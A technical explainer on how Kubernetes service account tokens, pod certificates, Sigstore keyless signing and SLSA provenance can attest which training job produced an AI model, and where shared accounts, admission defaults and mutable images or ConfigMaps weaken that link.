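# Workload identity and keyless signing for attesting model training jobs

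## How a cluster sees a training job, and what a signed record of it needs

A workload identity is a credential that a computing platform issues to running software based on information the platform has about it, so the software needs no stored password or key. Keyless signing uses a throwaway key to sign files, with a short-lived certificate that ties the key to an identity, so nobody has to guard a long-lived key. Together they let a job that trains an AI model sign the model it produces, and let other people check that signature later. Attesting a training job means making a signed record that links a model to the job that produced it. How useful the record is depends on whether the identity refers to one job with its exact instructions or only to an account under which that job and many others ran.

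### Nodes, pods and jobs

Much of the machinery is part of Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across a group of machines, called a cluster. Each physical or virtual machine is a node, and an agent on it called the kubelet starts and stops programs. The control plane is the set of platform components that accepts jobs, decides which node runs what, and keeps the records. It receives requests through its API server. Tenants, the people who submit jobs, cannot modify the control plane.

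Programs on a cluster run in containers, which package a program with the libraries and files it needs. The kubelet starts each container from a stored image. A pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes deploys, is one or more containers that share storage and a network address. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, the scheduler assigns each pod to a node once, and the pod stays there until it finishes, someone deletes it, or the node fails. Any replacement is a new pod with a new unique ID, possibly on another node.

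People rarely create pods by hand. A researcher submits a Job, an object containing a pod template and the number of pods to run. The Job controller, a control-plane program, then creates the pods and starts a new one when one fails, as Kubernetes' *Jobs* explains. In an "indexed" Job, each pod also gets a number, which the worker uses to identify its share of the work.

Large training runs often need more than a plain Job. *Introducing JobSet* (Vega-Myhre, Gharaibeh and Hannon, 2025) presents an object that manages several Jobs as one. If any of them fails, the JobSet controller can recreate them all, and training resumes from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Kubeflow Trainer, a tool for distributed training, has a higher-level object called TrainJob, which uses JobSet underneath, according to Kubeflow's *Overview*. The document a researcher submits may therefore be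 two or three steps removed from the pods that do the training.

That submitted document is the job specification, which lists the images, commands, environment, volumes and number of workers. It can leave out a lot. Red Hat's *Running Kubeflow Trainer v2-based distributed training workloads* includes a complete TrainJob that runs a script, `train.py`, on three nodes with two GPUs each. The script is stored in a ConfigMap, a separate object for configuration data, which the TrainJob refers to by name. The TrainJob also refers by name to a template, maintained by the platform administrator, that provides the container setup. Someone can therefore change the training by editing the ConfigMap before the pods start, without changing the specification.

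### Namespaces and service accounts

A namespace is a division of the cluster, typically one per team or project. According to Kubernetes' *Namespaces*, object names need to be unique only within a namespace, and nodes do not belong to any namespace. Pods from different teams can therefore run on the same node unless the administrator prevents it.

Within a namespace, pods run under service accounts, which are named accounts for software instead of people. According to Kubernetes' *Service Accounts*, every namespace has an account named `default`, and a pod runs under it unless its specification names another. Kubernetes gives the pod a short-lived token for its account and renews it. Users can set the account only when creating the pod or in a pod template, and can't change it for an existing pod, according to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*.

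The tenant makes that choice, though, and Kubernetes does little to restrict it. Anyone allowed to create pods in a namespace can run them as any service account there. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* concludes that "boundaries within a namespace should be considered weak". An outsider can learn from an account name which namespace a pod ran in, but very little about who started the pod or what it was for.

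### A 21-day job under a shared account

Suppose that a researcher fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on new data. The job has 64 pods with 8 GPUs each, 512 GPUs in all, and runs for 21 days. The researcher submits it to the namespace `research` under the service account `trainer`, which other researchers also use for their own jobs. Written as a plain Job, the core of the specification looks like this:

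```yaml
kind: Job
metadata:
  name: finetune
  namespace: research
spec:
  completions: 64
  parallelism: 64
  completionMode: Indexed
  template:
    spec:
      serviceAccountName: trainer
      containers:
      - name: worker
        image: registry.example.com/finetune:v3
        command: ["python", "/workspace/train.py"]
        resources:
          limits:
            nvidia.com/gpu: 8
```

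The set of pods will probably change during the three weeks. With one pod per node, the job uses 64 × 21 = 1,344 node-days. If a node fails once in 1,000 days on average (an assumption for illustration), one or two failures can be expected during the job, and each replacement pod will have a new ID. The identity of a single pod or node is therefore too narrow to represent the job, and the account `trainer` is too broad.

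Kubernetes also lets a user with the right permission change a running pod by replacing a container's image or adding a temporary container for debugging. The pod object has a counter that starts at 1 and increases when an image changes, but the counter is lost when the pod is deleted.

On the last day, one of the pods writes out the finished model. Months later, somebody who wants to use the model has the file, and perhaps a copy of the specification, and needs to know whether the file came from that job, run as submitted. A record could establish only part of this. For instance, it might show that the file is intact and came from the cluster, but not whether it came from the 21-day job or a colleague's.

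### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash or digest. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file. If a model of several hundred gigabytes has the expected digest, it is the expected model. Because the hash depends only on the file's bytes, two copies of the specification above that differ by one space have unrelated hashes, even though Kubernetes would run them identically.

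A signer computes a digital signature from a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone who had the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not show who that was, when they signed, or whether the signed statement is true.

An X.509 certificate is a small file that connects a public key to a name, in the same format that secure websites use. It contains the key, the name, a start and end time, and the signature of a certificate authority that vouches for the connection. A verifier who trusts the authority first checks the authority's signature, then uses the key in the certificate to check the signature on the model. The certificate is only as reliable as the authority's check on whoever requested it. Keyless signing automates this check. Sigstore's *Overview* describes a process in which the signing program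 creates a key pair in memory and presents an identity token. Sigstore's authority checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the new public key to the identity. The program then destroys the private key.

### Tokens that an outsider can check

The identity token in that exchange is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a short signed text made up of statements known as claims. Four of them matter most:

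| Claim | Meaning | For a pod of the 21-day job |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` (issuer) | The service that signed the token | `https://cluster.example.com` |
| `sub` (subject) | The identity that the token stands for | `system:serviceaccount:research:trainer` |
| `aud` (audience) | The service that should accept the token | `sigstore` |
| `exp` (expiry) | The time after which the token is void | A short time after issue |

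A colleague's pod under `trainer` gets the same issuer and subject, and the same audience if it requests it, though Kubernetes adds further claims, some of which identify the pod. A token is also easier to misuse than a certificate because anyone with a copy can use it without a private key, which is why short lifetimes and narrow audiences matter.

The API server signs these tokens, and for years it was generally the only system that could check them, because Kubernetes had no standard way to distribute the public keys. Kubernetes' *Service Account signing key retrieval* (2018) proposed using the one from OpenID Connect (OIDC), a widely used login standard, and the feature became stable in Kubernetes 1.21. A verifier outside the cluster first confirms that the address in the token's `iss` claim is on its own list of trusted issuers. It then adds `/.well-known/openid-configuration` to that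 address and fetches a small document that gives the location of the issuer's public keys. It picks the key whose ID matches the one in the token's header, checks the signature, and then checks the expiry and audience. By default, only service accounts in the cluster can read the document and keys from the API server, so an administrator has to give outside verifiers access. If the cluster has no public internet address, its operators can publish the document and keys at another location.

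The API server rejects a pod's token once the pod is gone, but an outsider who checks the token only against the published keys can't tell, and will accept it until it expires. Kubernetes therefore recommends checking tokens with the API server, though a public signing service cannot do that for every private cluster. Relying on published keys also requires trusting the issuer, because whoever controls the private signing key, or the web address where verifiers look for the public ones, can create a valid token for any account in the cluster.

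### What a provenance statement contains

A bare signature on the model file would show that some holder of an identity signed it. To record how the model came about, the signer needs to sign a statement. The usual format comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework for protecting software from tampering. SLSA calls the statement provenance. Its designers had software builds in mind, in which a platform turns source code into a program, but a training job fits the same form:

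| Field | Content | For the 21-day job |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | The artifact and its digest | The hash of the model file |
| `builder.id` | An address that stands for the platform | The organisation's training cluster |
| `externalParameters` | The inputs that the tenant controls | The job specification or its digest |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Artifacts that the build fetched, so far as the platform knows them | The container image, the starting model, the dataset |

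SLSA treats the external parameters as untrusted. The platform attests that the researcher submitted these values, but the later user still has to compare them with what the job should have been. When a client sends its configuration straight to the platform, as a researcher does with a Job, SLSA recommends recording the configuration's digest among these parameters. It prefers that the platform read the configuration from version control, because a digest helps only someone who knows which digest to expect. At SLSA's strictest current build level, the parameters must also be complete, meaning that no outside party can influence the build in any other way. An editable ConfigMap missing from the record would break this rule, and so would a colleague's ability to swap the image of a running pod.

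The rest depends on the builder identity, which SLSA defines as standing for everyone and everything that a user must trust to run the build faithfully and record it, including the hardware and the people who operate the service. Anyone can type a `builder.id`, so only the signature on the statement makes it credible, and SLSA tells users to accept only particular pairs of signer and builder. A builder identity is therefore only as trustworthy as the process that issues the signer's credentials. Suppose a verifier accepts any statement about the training cluster signed by `trainer`. Every researcher who can start a pod in `research` can then obtain that identity and sign an acceptable statement that pairs any file with any specification. This makes all of those researchers part of the builder, whether or not the organisation meant to trust them in that role.

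Under SLSA, users must always trust some platform, and the advice is to trust few and harden those. The attack on the software company SolarWinds shows the risk of choosing badly, since the attacker compromised the build platform itself and inserted malicious code during each build. Withholding the signing identity from tenants prevents a much easier attack, in which a tenant forges the builder's signature. Tekton Chains, a component for build pipelines on Kubernetes, does this by waiting for a run to finish, taking a snapshot of the run's record, and then writing and signing the provenance itself. But it takes the digest of the output from a result that the run has written. In an example in Tekton's *SLSA Provenance*, a step named `dummy-build` builds nothing and prints a fixed image digest, which Chains would go on to sign as the product of that run. A training job under the same arrangement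 could still report the hash of a model that it never trained.

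## What it means to bind an identity to a job specification

An identity bound to one job specification would be much narrower than the shared account `trainer`. It would also make a falsely reported model hash easier to catch, because a job reports a false hash only if someone wrote its code to do so. A verifier who knows which specification the platform used to start the signer can find and read that code.

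Let S be the job specification. The specification digest is

d = H(canon(S))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and canon is a fixed procedure for turning S into bytes, so that two copies that differ only in layout give the same digest. An identity is bound to S if it meets three binding conditions:

1. Naming: the identity carries d, or an identifier that a trusted, unalterable record maps to d.
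2. Exclusivity: only processes that the platform started from S can obtain the identity.
3. Stability: S cannot change while the identity is valid, or the platform withdraws the identity when S changes.

### How each condition can fail

Suppose the platform gives the 21-day job an identity called `job-4821`, issues it only to that job's pods and freezes the specification. A signature under that identity comes from one job whose instructions never changed, but the verifier can't tell from the signature what those instructions were. The cluster's copy of the Job may already be gone, because users can delete Jobs and Kubernetes can delete them automatically after they finish, either immediately or after a delay the user sets. A verifier who checks the signature months later needs a record of the specification that outlasts the Job and that tenants can't edit.

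Exclusivity can fail even when the identity names a specification that stays the same. Suppose an administrator achieves this by creating a service account just for this job, using the 64 characters of d as its name, and forbidding changes to the Job. A colleague who can create pods in `research` can still start an unrelated pod under the new account and sign with it. The colleague may not need a pod, because according to Kubernetes, a user with permission to create `serviceaccounts/token` can request tokens for existing accounts directly. Someone who opens a shell in one of the job's pods also gets the identity for a process that S does not describe.

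The platform can also give an identity to the wrong pods, even if no one steals it. A Job recognises its pods by a label, and Kubernetes normally picks a unique value for it. The Kubernetes documentation describes a case where users might choose the value themselves. They delete a Job but leave its pods running, then create a new Job with a different pod template and the same label. The new Job then takes control of the old pods. If the platform issued identities according to the Job that currently controls a pod, pods started from the old specification would get the identity of the new one.

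Kubernetes normally forbids changes to a Job's pod template, which helps meet the stability condition, but it makes exceptions for suspended Jobs, which have no running pods. Many clusters use a queue controller, a program that holds Jobs in suspension and decides when each may start. *KEP-2926* (2021), a Kubernetes design proposal, allowed such controllers to edit the template's labels, annotations and the fields that steer pods to particular nodes, as long as the Job had never started. Most of these edits affect only where the job runs.

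Newer versions of Kubernetes allow edits that can affect the model. Version 1.36 turned on by default a feature that lets a controller change the CPU, memory and GPU amounts of a suspended Job (Kubernetes, 2026). In the announcement's example, a training Job requests 4 GPUs, and the controller lowers the request to 2 because only 2 are available. Lowering the 21-day job's request from 8 GPUs per pod to 4 would likewise leave it with 256 GPUs instead of 512. If `train.py` processes a fixed number of examples per GPU at each step, each step would then cover half as many examples, and the finished model would be different.

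The specification can also change partway through a run. Someone can suspend the Job on day 10, wait for all its pods to end, lower the GPU count and resume. The person or program making the edit needn't have created the Job or be a cluster administrator. An identity issued on day 1 would still carry the digest of the 8-GPU specification. To meet the stability condition, the platform would have to withdraw that identity and issue one with the new digest, and an accurate record of the model would list both.

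### What an identity can name

The identities that a platform might issue for the 21-day job differ in what they let a verifier rule out:

| The identity names | The verifier can rule out | The verifier cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A node | Processes on other machines | Any team's pod on the same node |
| A namespace and service account | Pods under other accounts | A colleague's job under `trainer` |
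| A pod, by its unique ID | Every other pod | A different specification, without a record of what the pod ran |
| A Job object, by its unique ID | Every other Job, including a second submission of the same file | Edits to the Job, without a record of each version |
| A specification digest | Jobs with any other specification | Another run of the same specification |

Each row assumes that only the named thing can obtain the identity, which the platform has to ensure separately.

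A pod or Job identity can still meet the naming condition if a record links it to d. The control plane tracks which Job each pod belongs to, so it could keep a signed list that maps pod IDs to a Job ID and the Job ID to d. One digest is enough for all 64 workers because, according to the Kubernetes documentation, the pods of such a Job share the same image, command and volumes, and almost the same environment variables; the main difference is the worker's index. A Job's name would be a poor substitute for its ID because a researcher can delete `finetune` and submit something else under the same name.

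The digest identifies the instructions most precisely, but it doesn't identify a particular run. If the researcher submits the same file twice, both runs have the same digest but can produce different models, for example because they start from different random numbers. A verifier who needs to know which run produced a model file therefore needs the Job's unique ID as well as the digest.

### Which bytes to hash

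People usually write specifications in YAML, which allows many layouts for the same content. The canon step can convert the YAML to JSON, a stricter text format, and then write that in a standard form. *RFC 8785* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman) defines one way to do this, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme. It removes optional spaces and sorts each object's fields by name, so anyone who starts with the same data gets the same bytes.

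But the data itself changes on the way into the cluster. During admission, the API server checks an object and may alter it before storing it. Here is one container from the 21-day job as the researcher submits it, with only two fields shown:

```yaml
containers:
- name: worker
  image: registry.example.com/finetune:v3
```

The researcher did not say when the node should download the image. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, the cluster then fills in `IfNotPresent` for an image with a tag other than `latest`, which tells the node to use a local copy if it has one. The stored version is:

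```yaml
containers:
- name: worker
  image: registry.example.com/finetune:v3
  imagePullPolicy: IfNotPresent
```

In canonical form, these become two different strings, the first 77 bytes long and the second 110:

```json
{"containers":[{"image":"registry.example.com/finetune:v3","name":"worker"}]}
{"containers":[{"image":"registry.example.com/finetune:v3","imagePullPolicy":"IfNotPresent","name":"worker"}]}
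```

Hashing the first string gives the submitted digest, d₁, and hashing the second gives the admitted digest, d₂. Canonicalization can't make the two match, because it only reorders and reformats the fields that are present and doesn't add Kubernetes' defaults.

A real Job changes more than this. The Kubernetes documentation shows a small Job that computes digits of π, both as written and as stored. The stored version adds a dozen or so settings, including the number of pods, the scheduler's name and a 30-second grace period for shutting down. It also adds a randomly generated ID to the Job's labels, the selector that finds its pods and the pod template. If canon keeps that ID, submitting the same file twice gives two different admitted digests.

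Administrators can make further changes to the object through mutating webhooks, which are programs that the API server calls during admission. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives examples that set default resource limits, require containers to run without administrator rights, or add a sidecar, a helper container that runs beside the main one. These webhooks do not run in a consistent order, so a later one can overwrite an earlier one's edit. Validating webhooks, which can only accept or reject an object, run after all the mutating ones. A digest computed during validation therefore covers the final object, while one computed by a mutating webhook may be out of date before the object is stored.

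### When added defaults break a signature

Tekton, the pipeline system whose Chains component signs provenance, has run into this problem. Tekton's *Trusted Resources* documents an early-stage feature that lets an author sign a Task or a Pipeline, the objects that define what a pipeline does. The signature goes into an annotation on the object. Tekton checks the signature before a run, and if the check fails, it marks the run as failed and stops it. The checking code computes a checksum of the object in JSON form, according to its Go package documentation on pkg.go.dev.

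Signature verification works for definitions that Tekton fetches from a remote source such as a Git repository, because nothing has altered those files since the author signed them. It can fail for definitions stored in the cluster. If the author left out any default values, Tekton's mutating webhook fills them in during admission, and the definition no longer matches its signature. The Tekton project therefore tells authors to write out every default value before they submit a definition.

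Ignoring whatever webhooks change would be the wrong fix. Red Hat's *Complete Trusted Resources (TEP-0091) implementation*, a planning page for its version of Tekton, lists protection against unauthorized changes by mutating webhooks as one reason for the feature. The check can't distinguish a harmless default from a malicious edit, because both change the bytes. Writing out the defaults keeps the check strict, but the author has to know all of them, and an upgrade that adds a new one could break the signature again.

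Another approach is to ignore only particular fields. Kyverno is a tool that checks Kubernetes objects against rules. Its *verify manifest integrity* gives a policy that verifies a signed Deployment, an object that runs copies of a service. The policy ignores `spec.replicas`, the number of copies, so that other teams can change it without a new signature. This is usually safe for a web service, but the closest field in a training Job is `parallelism`, the number of pods that run at once, and changing that could change the model. Anyone designing a canonical form for training jobs therefore has to decide field by field what to ignore, and can safely leave out little beyond generated IDs, timestamps and the Job's current status.

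Both digests are worth recording. A researcher or reviewer can compute the submitted digest from a file in version control before the job runs, but it doesn't cover any container that a webhook adds. The admitted digest does cover added containers, though an outsider can't easily predict its value. If the control plane signs a record containing both digests and a copy of the admitted specification, a verifier can compare the two versions and judge each difference. The binding conditions have to apply to the admitted version, because the platform creates the pods from it. On a cluster with a queue controller, the platform should compute the admitted digest when the Job leaves suspension, since the controller may edit the Job after admission.

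Even then, the pods may differ from the Job. The Job controller creates the 64 pods after the Job is stored, and each one goes through admission separately, so a webhook that acts only on pods can add a sidecar that isn't in the Job. Otherwise identical pods would also differ from each other if the webhook put the current time in the sidecar's name, which Kubernetes warns against. In a long job, a pod that replaces a failed one on day 15 may pass through a newer version of a webhook than the first 64 did. To enforce exclusivity, the platform would need to compare each pod with the Job's template and allow only a known list of additions.

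### What a perfect digest leaves out

Even if the verifier has the right digest for every pod, the digest covers only the text of the specification, which leaves out much of what determines the model.

The clearest case is the image, which can change while the specification and d stay the same. The specification of the 21-day job names `finetune:v3`, and `v3` is a tag that someone with write access to the registry can move to a different image. If a colleague moves it on day 12, the running pods continue with the old code. When a node fails on day 15, the replacement pod may start on a node with no local copy, download the new image and join the training with different code. The Kubernetes documentation warns that moving a tag can leave a mix of pods running old and new code.

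Editing a ConfigMap also leaves d unchanged, even after the pods have started. Kubernetes' *ConfigMaps* explains that files mounted from a ConfigMap usually update in running pods after a short delay, while environment variables keep their old values until the pod restarts. A Python program normally loads its main script once, at startup, so if the script were in a ConfigMap and someone edited it during the run, existing workers would continue with the old version and a replacement worker would start with the new one. Marking the ConfigMap as immutable prevents edits, but a user with the right permissions can still delete it and create another with the same name and different contents.

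A ConfigMap can hold at most 1 MiB, so datasets and starting models have to be stored elsewhere, usually in shared storage. The specification gives a volume and a path, so anyone who can write to that volume can change the training data without changing d. Code that the job downloads from the internet when it starts can also change without changing d.

### Pinning references by digest

A specification can close part of this gap by including the digest of each thing it refers to. Kubernetes accepts an image digest in place of a tag, and then runs the same image every time it starts the container. Because the image digest is part of S, changing the code in the image requires changing S, which gives a new d.

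Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* points out that digests are inconvenient because nobody knows an image's digest until after publishing it, so the specification needs an update after every build. Some clusters automate this with an admission program that replaces tags with digests. The digest then appears only in the admitted version of the specification, and it identifies whatever image the tag pointed to at admission, which may not be the one the researcher tested. The program also needs to edit the Job's template, because if it edits only the individual pods, a replacement pod on day 15 can get a different digest from the others.

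Tekton's *Securing HTTP Resolver with Digest Verification* (2026) describes an optional setting that extends pinning to pipeline definitions fetched from a web address. The user gives the expected SHA-256 or SHA-512 digest with the address. Tekton downloads the file, hashes it and stops with an error if the digests differ. Without the setting, Tekton runs whatever the address returns, so a platform that relies on pinning would have to reject runs that omit the digest.

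Kubernetes has no equivalent check for ConfigMaps or for files on shared storage. A researcher can put a hash in a ConfigMap's name, but Kubernetes won't compare it with the contents. The training program can do the checking instead:

```yaml
image: registry.example.com/finetune@sha256:<image digest>
command: ["python", "/workspace/train.py",
          "--data-digest", "sha256:<digest of the file list>"]
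```

Here `--data-digest` is an option that the researcher adds to `train.py`. Its value is the digest of a list of every data file's name and hash. The script first checks the list, then checks each file against it and stops if one doesn't match. The specification fixes the expected digest, and the image digest fixes the code that does the checking, provided `train.py` is in the image and no volume is mounted over `/workspace`. The script has to hash the data as it reads it and use the same bytes it hashed, because the job reads its data for 21 days and someone could replace a file after a single check at the start.

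## Identities that Kubernetes issues itself: service account tokens and pod certificates

A researcher can pin a training job's code and data in the specification, but the job still needs an identity before it can sign the model. Kubernetes issues two kinds of identity, service account tokens and pod certificates. Pod certificates, which became stable in version 1.37 in August 2026, are X.509 certificates with their own private keys. A token never contains a digest of the specification, and a pod certificate contains one only if someone writes software to add it. However, Kubernetes issues both for a particular pod, which is much closer to a job than the shared account `trainer` is.

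### How a token reaches a pod

Kubernetes used to store service account tokens in Secrets, the objects it uses for passwords and keys. Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* (2019) explains that these tokens had no audience, so any service that received one could use it to impersonate the pod to any other service. They also had no expiry time, so a stolen token worked for as long as the account existed. The replacement, stable since version 1.22, issues tokens on request through the TokenRequest API. Each token has an audience and an expiry time, and the API server can tie it to one pod.

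By default, every pod gets a token for talking to the API server. To sign with Sigstore, the 21-day job needs another token with a different audience, so the researcher adds a projected volume to the pod template. This is a directory that the kubelet fills with files:

```yaml
containers:
- name: worker
  volumeMounts:
  - name: signing-token
    mountPath: /var/run/signing
volumes:
- name: signing-token
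  projected:
    sources:
    - serviceAccountToken:
        audience: sigstore
        expirationSeconds: 3600
        path: token
```

These lines are part of the job specification, so the specification digest d covers them. Because all the workers share one template, all 64 pods get a signing token, although only one of them writes the finished model. Each pod gets its token as follows:

1. The scheduler assigns the pod to a node. The kubelet on that node sends the API server a TokenRequest for `trainer`, giving the audience, the lifetime, and the pod's name and unique ID (UID).
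2. The API server checks that the pod is on that kubelet's node. An admission check called NodeRestriction also rejects a kubelet's request if it doesn't name a pod. Someone who takes over one node can therefore get tokens only for the pods on it.
3. The API server fills in the claims, signs them and returns the token.
4. The kubelet writes the token to `/var/run/signing/token` and starts the container.
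5. When the token has used up 80% of its lifetime, or is more than 24 hours old, the kubelet requests a new one and replaces the file.

According to Kubernetes' *Projected Volumes*, a token lasts one hour by default, but a pod can request a different lifetime of at least ten minutes. Administrators can also set a maximum. The kubelet renews a one-hour token about every 48 minutes, so each pod in the 21-day job uses about 630 tokens, and the whole job uses about 40,000.

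The job needs only one of these tokens, at the end. `train.py` should read the file just before signing, because a token it read at startup would have expired almost three weeks earlier. A container that mounts the token through `subPath`, an option for mounting only part of a volume, would also be left with an expired token, because the kubelet doesn't update files mounted that way.

Any container in the pod that mounts the volume can read the token, unless file permissions prevent it. If the pod specification gives every container the same user ID, the kubelet makes the file readable only by that user. Otherwise, every user in the containers that mount the volume may be able to read it. Mounting the volume only in the container that signs prevents ordinary sidecars from reading the token.

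### What the token contains

The part of a token that holds its claims is called the payload. For worker 17 of the 21-day job, it could look like this, with comments added after the double slashes:

```jsonc
{
  "iss": "https://cluster.example.com",   // the cluster
  "sub": "system:serviceaccount:research:trainer",
  "aud": ["sigstore"],                    // who should accept it
  "iat": 1793145600,                      // time of issue
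  "nbf": 1793145600,                      // not valid before
  "exp": 1793149200,                      // expiry, one hour later
  "jti": "3f0c8a52-6d1e-4b7a-9c35-81e2f4a6d970",  // this token's ID
  "kubernetes.io": {
    "namespace": "research",
    "serviceaccount": {
      "name": "trainer",
      "uid": "b8d1e6f4-2a93-4c08-8f57-0e6c9d3a7b12"
    },
    "pod": {
      "name": "finetune-17-x7k2p",
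      "uid": "5c29f7ae-91b4-4de3-a860-7f3d2b8c1e45"
    },
    "node": {
      "name": "gpu-node-203",
      "uid": "e47a0b3d-58c6-4f19-b2d7-96a1c5e8f034"
    }
  }
}
```

The pod's UID is the narrowest identifier of running software in the payload. The Job controller builds the pod's name from the Job's name and the worker's index, but the name doesn't prove that the Job created the pod, because a colleague who can create pods in `research` can also give one a name that starts with `finetune-17`. The payload has no field for the Job's UID, the container image or the command.

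Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* added the node details and the token's ID. It also made it possible to tie a token directly to a node, so that the token stops working when someone deletes the node's record from the cluster. These features arrived over several releases:

| Feature | Alpha | Beta | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node name and UID in a pod's token | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Token ID (`jti`) | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
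| Checking tokens tied to a node | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Issuing tokens tied to a node | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

A service that can independently identify the calling machine can compare it with the node named in the token and reject a stolen copy sent from elsewhere. The API server writes the token's ID to the audit log, a record of requests to the cluster, both when it issues the token and when someone uses the token with the API server. An administrator can therefore trace a suspicious request back to whoever originally asked for the token.

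KEP-4193 lists adding any other node information as a non-goal. It also adds no other pod properties and does not include the identity of whoever requested the token. Service account tokens come in only one form, with standard claims (Kubernetes, 2026), so adding an image digest or a specification digest would require a further change to Kubernetes.

An operator can't get around this by replacing the software that signs the tokens. Kubernetes' *KEP-740* (2019), stable since version 1.36, lets the API server use an external signer, such as a hardware security module or a cloud provider's key service. Previously, the API server had to load its signing key from a file, and anyone with privileged access to that file could copy the key and forge tokens. With an external signer, the API server sends the complete claims, gets back a header and a signature, and assembles the token itself. The header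 may contain only the algorithm, the key's ID and the token type, so the signer has nowhere to add a digest.

External signing makes the key harder to steal, but anyone who can send requests to the signer could still ask it to sign false claims. KEP-740 therefore makes the signer available only through a local socket on the API server's machine, and operators have to protect that socket with file permissions or the signer's own access checks.

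### Checking a token with and without the API server

A service that can reach the cluster can check a token by sending it to the API server's TokenReview interface. The API server checks the signature, expiry time and audience, then looks up the pod and service account. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, the API server rejects the token if the pod no longer exists or a pod with the same name now has a different UID. If the pod is still being deleted, the token stops working 60 seconds after the deletion time recorded on the pod. The API server doesn't check that the node in a pod's token still exists.

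An outside service that has only the cluster's published keys can't detect that a pod has been deleted. Suppose worker 17 gets a one-hour token at 14:00, someone copies it, and the researcher deletes the pod at 14:05. The API server starts rejecting the token within a minute or two, but the outside service accepts it until 15:00. If the token lasted ten minutes, the outside service would stop accepting it at 14:10.

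The API server checks whether the pod has been deleted, not whether it is still running. If a pod has finished its work but hasn't been deleted, its last token remains valid until it expires. Until then, someone who copied the token can still use it, even though the training program has ended.

The default token for the API server can last a year. Many older programs read their token once and never reloaded it, so KEP-1205 included a temporary measure to keep them working. Unless an administrator turns this measure off, the API server extends the token to one year but tells the kubelet to renew it as if it lasted about an hour. The API server still rejects the token once its pod is gone. An outside service that accepted tokens with the API server's audience would not have this protection, and could accept a copy for most of a year after the job ended. A signing service should therefore require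 tokens issued for its own audience.

TokenReview also returns the pod's name and UID, the node and the token ID. A service inside the cluster can use the UID to fetch the pod object and read its image and the Job it belongs to, while the pod still exists. A service outside the cluster can use only the token's claims. Kubernetes does not formally document the structure of the claims under `kubernetes.io` and refers developers to its source code instead.

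### Why the namespace is the real boundary

Anyone who can create pods in the `research` namespace can run them as `system:serviceaccount:research:trainer`, so that subject does not prove that a token came from a particular set of jobs. According to the Kubernetes documentation, permission to create Jobs or other objects that manage pods is enough.

An administrator can allow a user to create Jobs in a namespace, but that permission doesn't depend on what the Jobs contain. When a Job's pod reaches the API server, an admission step rejects it if its service account doesn't exist, but doesn't check whether the user who created the Job has any right to use that account.

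A colleague could therefore submit a Job that sets `serviceAccountName: trainer`, requests a token for `sigstore` and runs a script that signs some other file. Every check described above would succeed, because the kubelet would be requesting a token for a real pod on its own node. Only the pod, node, times and token ID would distinguish the colleague's token from one issued to the real training job.

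A user with permission to create `serviceaccounts/token`, who needs no pod at all, can even tie a token to someone else's pod:

```
kubectl create token trainer -n research --audience=sigstore \
  --bound-object-kind=Pod --bound-object-name=finetune-17-x7k2p
```

The API server then returns a token with the name and UID of the researcher's pod, although the person running the command has never had access to that pod. The audit log would show that a person, not a kubelet, requested the token, but an outside verifier normally can't see the log. An administrator who wants the pod UID to count as evidence has to withhold this permission from tenants.

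Kubernetes' *KEP-1393* (2018) mentions that users can also obtain a service account's identity by creating Secrets. Kubernetes still fills Secrets of a special type with a token that never expires. These tokens are less of a threat to outside verifiers. Google Cloud notes that the old format always has the issuer `kubernetes/serviceaccount`, whatever the cluster, so a verifier that requires `https://cluster.example.com` would reject it.

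But administrators can control who creates pods in each namespace. If only one team's members can create pods in `research`, a token from that namespace narrows the possible signers to that team, the cluster's administrators, and anyone who has broken into a pod or node. A more specific account name doesn't narrow the list further. Kubernetes therefore recommends separate namespaces for workloads that need different levels of trust. Creating a namespace for one job, where nobody else could start anything, would make the token's subject much more informative.

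Isolation between namespaces still depends on other parts of the cluster. A pod with unrestricted access to its node's files can read data from other containers, including those in other namespaces. A user with even read permission on `nodes/proxy`, which gives access to the kubelet, can run commands in every pod on the node, bypassing admission control and audit logging.

Software flaws can also break the boundary. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-2270, in the controller for StatefulSets, which run copies of a program under fixed names. A user with write access to StatefulSets and their saved revisions in one namespace could get the controller to create a pod in another. If the user could also choose the pod's service account, the user would get a valid token from a namespace where they had no permissions. The September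 2026 patch releases, including 1.36.5 and 1.37.1, fix the flaw.

An administrator can make the boundary narrower than a namespace with an admission rule that limits which users can name `trainer`. The rule would have to cover Jobs and every other object that can produce pods. If it covered only pods, it would be applied to requests from the Job controller, which don't identify the researcher who submitted the Job.

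### Exchanging a token for a cloud identity

Training jobs often read their data from cloud storage, and pods on the largest cloud providers prove their identity with service account tokens, according to Kubernetes' announcement. HackerNoon's *Secure Pod Identity Across Clouds* covers Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's versions of this method, which are broadly similar. An administrator links a Kubernetes service account to a cloud identity, such as a role in Amazon Web Services or a managed identity in Microsoft Azure. Cloud software then exchanges the pod's token for short-lived credentials for that identity.

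The exchange can lose information in the token. If the link depends only on the issuer and the subject, the researcher's 64 pods and a colleague's pod all get the same cloud role, because they all run as `trainer`. A storage service that receives only the role can't tell the pods apart. To keep them distinguishable, the provider would have to copy each pod's UID into the new credentials or into a log that a verifier can consult.

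If a platform signs models with a cloud identity instead of the original Kubernetes token, that identity can't be more specific than the service account unless the provider passes on details of the pod. Anyone designing such a system should therefore inspect the credentials that the provider issues.

### How a pod gets a certificate

A job proves its identity with a token by sending a copy to each service, and any of those services could then use the copy to impersonate the job. A short token lifetime reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Kubernetes' announcement gives this as the main reason for pod certificates. With a certificate, the job proves its identity by signing something with a private key, which never has to leave the node.

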